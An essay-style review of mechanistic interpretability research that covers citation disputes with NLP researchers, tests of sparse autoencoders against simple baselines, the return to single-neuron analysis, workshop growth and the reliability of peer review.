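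The charge of misattribution was correct about an influential guide, but the research papers credited the right work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda's 2022 guide attributed activation patching to Meng and colleagues. They say it also classed the technique as mechanistic but classed Meng and colleagues' paper, which used it, as non-mechanistic. By September 2023 Nanda was crediting earlier work. The abstract of *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) cites Vig and colleagues for the technique, as does the ICML workshop's call for papers.

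The missing credit could also have affected people's experiments, because a newcomer who knew only the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues would have learned a method that Zhang and Nanda advised against. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, with replacing key words with similar ones, as Vig and colleagues had. In one test of factual recall, adding noise produced a peak two to five times as high, which made the relevant computation look more concentrated. They recommended replacing words because noise may put the model into states it wouldn't normally enter.

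### Sparse autoencoders and their precedents

Researchers published work on sparse autoencoders by all the main routes. Lee Sharkey and colleagues posted an early report on a forum in 2022. Trenton Bricken and colleagues published a much larger study in Transformer Circuits in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, released a preprint of their study in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, in 2024.

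NLP researchers had been interested in sparse representations for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven papers from 2018 to 2023, some of them about sparse attention or sparse interventions. The closest to the newer sparse autoencoder studies is *SPINE* (2018), in which Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to make word embeddings easier to interpret. Those embeddings gave each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas the newer studies analysed activations that a language model computes for each passage. In both cases, researchers used the tool in the hope of getting interpretable features.

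One complaint on social media supports this mixed verdict. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in one post had appeared before, "modulo the autoencoder bit", and that the post failed to acknowledge much of the earlier work. Ravfogel didn't count the autoencoder as repetition, but suspected that many of the findings didn't need it.

Later credit has gone mostly to the best-known papers. When the ICML workshop's call for papers mentions recent successes with sparse autoencoders, it cites only Bricken and colleagues. It cites Cunningham and colleagues elsewhere, but never the forum report or *SPINE*. The omission is minor, since a call for papers isn't a literature review. More surprisingly, Saphra and Wiegreffe also leave out the forum report. They credit Anthropic's study with inspiring the flurry of work that followed. Researchers on both sides seem to overlook work published outside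 the venues they usually read.

### What the newcomers brought

Despite their complaints, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. NLP researchers had already described what individual attention heads did, and the community's work on induction heads also explained how pairs of heads interact. Mechanistic researchers also used causal tests to support their interpretations of attention patterns more often than earlier researchers had.

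They also brought money and students. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have given millions of dollars in grants. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked incoming PhD students which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. Many NLP researchers then adopted the label for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of this funding could disappear if the AI safety community loses interest.

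This is a good reason to welcome the newcomers, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about citation. Missing references do more harm in a larger field, because more students learn its history from the same few guides. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular introductions often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022.

### From forums to conference workshops

Mechanistic researchers were moving towards academic venues by 2023. That year Nanda described the effort of revising one of his projects to suit academic interests and language, hoping to attract academics to the field. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was held at ICML in Vienna on July 27, 2024. Nanda called it a lagging indicator of the field's legitimacy, meaning that recognition came after the field was established.

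The seven organisers came from both communities and included Nanda and Chan, as well as Geiger and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University. In their call for papers, they acknowledged that industry and academia often worked separately, with slightly different terminology. Reviewing was double-blind, and submissions were non-archival. Authors could submit four or eight pages, plus appendices that reviewers didn't have to read. The organisers also invited rigorous negative results, software, tutorials and distillations of poorly explained ideas, so authors could get recognition for the kind of explanatory work that Distill had tried to reward.

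The workshop received 143 submissions and accepted 93, or 65%. Some of its critics took part, including Saphra, who was on the panel, and Belinkov, who co-wrote one of the papers. One of the five prize-winning papers tested the hypothesis that circuits explain a model's behaviour, and another discussed problems with the counterfactual methods researchers use to find causes.

A second workshop took place at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in December 2025. NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025) page lists Olah as a keynote speaker, alongside Been Kim of Google DeepMind and Sarah Schwettmann of the research organisation Transluce. Olah gave his talk, *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025), remotely. More relevant to the citation dispute, the official NeurIPS (2025) programme lists Wiegreffe as an organiser, a year after she co-wrote *Mechanistic?*.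 Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at over 600. They proposed a third workshop focused on a newer disagreement, between researchers who want to understand models fully and those who favour more pragmatic goals.

That workshop took place at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The organisers had room for only about 200 posters, so they accepted other papers as virtual posters. In 2024 they turned away work that a conference or journal had already accepted. In their newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), they welcomed papers that the main conference had accepted, which made the workshop more of a meeting place for the field.

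The growth is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it appears. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author on six. The organisers suspected that AI tools had contributed to the increase. They rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or serious fabrication in their references. Reviewers were using AI too. Detection software flagged 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but the change from 2024, when almost all reviews looked human-written, is large.

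### How far the communities have come together

The clearest joint statement is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which TMLR published in September 2025. Its authors include Sharkey, Nanda and Casper, two members of Anthropic's interpretability team, and academics such as Geva and David Bau. They agreed on a list of problems to work on, which suggests that the old division matters less than it did, though it doesn't show that people now read and cite each other's earlier papers.

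They also published it in a machine learning journal, and the mechanistic workshops have all been at machine learning conferences. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues in 2023, and BlackboxNLP held a panel that year to discuss the divide. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded there that his community's move towards peer review had not extended to specialised NLP venues. The ACL has since dropped the preprint policy that had put off some mechanistic researchers, but the two groups still have different interests. NLP researchers draw more on linguistics and on automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines.

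Methods have crossed over more easily. For example, one of the 28 full papers accepted at BlackboxNLP 2025 presents a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

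## What counts as rigorous evidence, and whether peer review supplies it

Reviewers at machine learning conferences tend to look for benchmarks, error bars and significance tests. Olah and Jermyn, of Anthropic's interpretability team, think this habit can mislead people in a field as young as theirs. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), they observed that most scientists train in mature disciplines, where everyone knows what the standard measurements mean. Interpretability researchers have no such agreement, and still dispute whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features.

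### Precise numbers that mislead

Some papers define a metric, assert that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it carefully. Olah and Jermyn call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for research that copies the outward form of science. The error bars show how precise the measurement is, but they don't show whether the metric tracks the property, which is the doubtful part.

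Even a sound statistic leaves out most of the data. The standard illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of eleven points that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. In all four, the average x is 9, the average y is 7.5 and the correlation is about 0.82. But when plotted, the first set is a loose upward line, the second is a smooth curve, the third is an exact line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical stack with one point far off to the side.

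Olah and Jermyn's other example is a mistake by their own team. Training a sparse autoencoder usually involves a penalty on the total activation of its features, which keeps most of them switched off. The team tried a penalty based on tanh, which levels off, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The summary statistics looked promising, but the researchers realised they were misleading when they later inspected the features themselves.

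They suggest that summary statistics remain popular partly because they are easy to defend. A researcher who presents a line plot is at least doing recognisable science, while one who presents a thousand pictures of neurons has to justify the method as well as the result, and probably has to build the software to display them.

To judge whether a qualitative result is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object under study rather than from noise or the instrument. For example, lens flare could not have produced the cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope. His finding would have been just as sound if he had first looked at hundreds of dull samples and not reported them. Olah and Jermyn think the weights between curve detectors in an image-recognition network show the same kind of structure, though people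 could still argue about what it means.

The pattern must also have no other possible source. Some saliency maps look impressively structured mostly because they reproduce the original photograph. Olah and Jermyn accept that qualitative researchers can very easily fool themselves. Their test has no agreed threshold, and the person applying it often hopes the pattern is real.

### The lesson of probing

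NLP researchers had learned to distrust high accuracy from probes, which are classifiers trained on a language model's activations. In the late 2010s, many of them trained probes to predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, and often took high accuracy as a sign that the model had learned grammar. But because the probe is itself trained, it may have learned the task on its own.

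In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

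Two kinds of probe identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy on ELMo, a language model of the time. A small neural network also scored about 93% on the random labels, for a selectivity of about 4 points. A simpler linear probe scored about 71% on the random labels, for a selectivity of about 26. Judged on part-of-speech accuracy alone, the two probes would have seemed equally informative about ELMo. Even with a selective probe, showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention such as activation patching.

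Another check is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions, because it tested so many small regions without correcting for chance findings. The paper describes how saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of random networks.

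They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. They also want researchers to ask whether the data could single out one explanation. This is compatible with Olah and Jermyn's essay, because the signal of structure requires checking whether a striking pattern has some other source, and comparison with a random network is a practical way to do that.

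### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders did poorly on the random-network test. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe the resulting features and scored how well the descriptions predicted when each feature was active. The average scores were similar for trained and random models. Some features of the trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but the usual averages often couldn't show this.

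One possible explanation is that text already has a lot of structure and a random network passes most of it on. If so, the autoencoder is reflecting its input, like a saliency map that reproduces the photograph. Autoencoders may still find things that a trained model has learned, but a high average interpretability score is weak evidence that they have.

*AxBench*, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, tested usefulness instead. The researchers took two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, along with sparse autoencoders that Google had released for them, and set two tasks. One was to detect whether a passage involved a given concept, and the other was to steer the model into writing about it. The simplest rival method for both was the difference in means:

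d = (average activation on text with the concept) − (average activation on text without it)

To detect the concept, the researchers measured how far a new activation pointed along d. To steer the model, they added d to its activations. On detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this difference-in-means method scored about 0.94 and the autoencoders about 0.70. On steering, which was scored from 0 to 2, difference in means got about 0.24, the autoencoders about 0.17, and asking the model in the prompt about 0.89.

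Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, came to a similar conclusion at the same conference. They trained probes on autoencoder features and on raw activations across 113 datasets, including hard cases with few examples or wrong labels. The probes on features sometimes did better on a single dataset but had no consistent advantage. Several other uses of the features looked promising until the researchers compared them with a stronger baseline.

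Defenders of autoencoders replied in two ways. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that people had been steering with the wrong features. Researchers usually choose a feature by looking at the text that activates it, but such features often have little effect on what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that need labelled examples. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the value of autoencoders lies in discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, while the negative results concern concepts a researcher has already chosen. This is a fair point, because the difference-in-means method needs examples of the concept first. But judging autoencoders by their discoveries makes them harder to test, since there is no obvious baseline to compare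 a discovery with.

The way researchers report reconstruction can also make autoencoders look better than they are. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's copy at just one layer usually made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Most papers reported the rise in loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale, which obscured this. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 means a much larger drop in capability than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda found this plausible but thought it hard to convert losses into computing power reliably. He added that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of these autoencoders.

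These tests bear on only some of the claims in Anthropic's self-published papers. They cast doubt on automated interpretability scores, a common kind of evidence, and on whether the features are the best tool for detection and steering. The tests used public models, so they didn't examine the autoencoders Anthropic trained on Claude. They also don't affect the original reason for using autoencoders. In a study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

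### The return to single neurons

Nick Cammarata, one of the main contributors to the Circuits thread, had helped establish that view, but in October 2026 he attacked it. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition. Goodfire, where he works, published the 26,000-word essay on its site as a "working hypothesis".

The early case rested heavily on two examples from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. The other was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah found it in 2019 and published it in Distill. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now reports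 that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of nobody who has published one.

This case is awkward for the signal of structure, because the connections were real but the explanation of them was mistaken. An editor could have asked for a second example before the paper became the standard illustration of superposition. The invited replications of *Toy Models of Superposition* couldn't have exposed the error, because they used artificial data.

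Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements later developed to help deep layers learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts that they would combine unrelated things instead.

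For language models his evidence is more preliminary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards all differed, so the gap between these numbers doesn't measure progress.

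Cammarata warns that his percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one thing. He would have preferred to leave the figure out, but early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one. The pressure towards summary statistics that Olah and Jermyn described came, in this case, from informal readers, not a journal.

Goodfire supplied firmer measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations for each piece raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron's role. Given the description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate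 the neuron. That test compared the passages with random text, so a vague description might pass it. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some have several.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic studied what each neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the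 same meaning if they move it to most other layers. Facts are spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had reported, but those neurons usually represent related concepts.

The test applies only to concepts a neuron adds at once, so a neuron could pass even if it added one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another. The finding is therefore weaker than Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, though it may be enough for tracing how a model reached a particular answer.

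*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then compared neurons with other methods, as *AxBench* had done for autoencoders. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as effective as trained methods for steering models.

### Whether the neuron papers credit earlier work

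Academics had published part of the argument before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), a team that included two leading contributors to *AxBench*, showed that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model as autoencoder features are, and used neurons to trace circuits. They presented the paper at ICML in July, three months before the essay. Reviewers had therefore assessed and accepted an important part of this correction, but the news coverage went to the unreviewed essay.

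Cammarata opens his essay by re-examining Anthropic's studies and a group of others, most of which he co-wrote. Tigges and colleagues give much fuller credit to earlier work. They say they are continuing an existing line of research and cite work on neurons by Mor Geva, Wes Gurnee and others from 2021 onwards, including an earlier version of Arora and Wu's. For the idea of superposition, they cite Sanjeev Arora's work on word embeddings, which Casper had accused the safety community of overlooking. Shone and Dunlap's introduction also cites many academic papers, mainly as the source of the objections they set out to answer.

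### Objections to the neuron papers

Experts were less impressed than the essay's online audience. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports three objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford, another of *AxBench*'s authors, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay misrepresented the field to the public. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. He also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

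The most detailed check came from a group posting under the name inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in one model, so the group repeated the test on 23 open ones. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons each model needed for each piece of text:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
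| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The group also noticed that Goodfire had left one always-active set of neurons out of its count. Including them raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. The title overstates the results, since needing many neurons doesn't make any of them hard to understand. But following one step of a large model's computation may require a person to read hundreds of thousands of neurons. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate next.

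TMLR, a journal, also published contrary evidence in 2025. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which a network's activations vary most. In the image classifier AlexNet, the neurons explained the network less completely than the principal components did and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this might be another case of an old architecture producing messy neurons, but nobody seems to have checked.

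*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile some of these findings. Linsefors expects features to overlap in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers communicate, because space there is scarce. She doesn't expect them to overlap in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream. None of this settles what happens in the leading companies' own models because, as *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out, outsiders don't know their architectures.

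Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from fully decomposing models towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning. Practical goals like this make it easier to compare a method with simple alternatives.

### How consistent peer review is

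The organisers of NeurIPS measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2021 they picked 10% of submissions at random (882 papers) and sent each to two independent committees. The two committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave a similar result.

A disagreement rate of 23% is high given that each committee accepted only roughly 23% of the papers. The disagreements split about evenly, so the first committee accepted and the second rejected around 11.5% of all papers, which is half of everything the first committee accepted. Of the papers the first committee rejected, the second would have accepted only about 15%, so review was much more reliable at identifying papers to turn down than at choosing the best. It was still clearly better than chance, since committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed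 on about 35% of them.

The experiment measured whether committees agreed, but two committees can accept the same mistaken paper, especially if neither reruns the code. This gives some support to the Distill editors' doubts about peer review, but *AxBench* and the study by Arora and colleagues were also peer reviewed. Authors who expect reviewers to ask for baselines have a reason to include them, even if acceptance is partly luck.

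### New kinds of journal

Mirror, one of two ventures of 2026 that depart from the usual way of publishing, is a journal of interpretability research that language models produce. The ICML workshop's organisers found fabricated references, which shows why someone needs to check research that is so quick to generate.

The Alignment Journal plans to pay its human reviewers and credit them by name, because its founders think researchers review too little when they get nothing for it. Reviewers would also write an abstract for each accepted paper, explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what its limitations are. This would give readers more information than acceptance alone, which the NeurIPS figures suggest is a noisy signal. The founders also want to use language models to flag checkable errors and find suitable reviewers, and hope to cut the time from submission to publication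 to about a month. When they announced the journal, it had an advisory board and philanthropic funding but no papers, and they expected to open submissions in April 2026 at the earliest.

The journal would help interpretability less than its name might suggest, because it is starting with conceptual and theoretical work, including the theory behind interpretability. Its founders think conferences serve that area badly. One of the managing editors told a reader that the journal had no plans yet to support replications of experiments, and that he personally thought they mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. Inneratom-ai's results suggest otherwise, at least for interpretability. The group repeated a published test on more models and found that neuron counts grow with model size.
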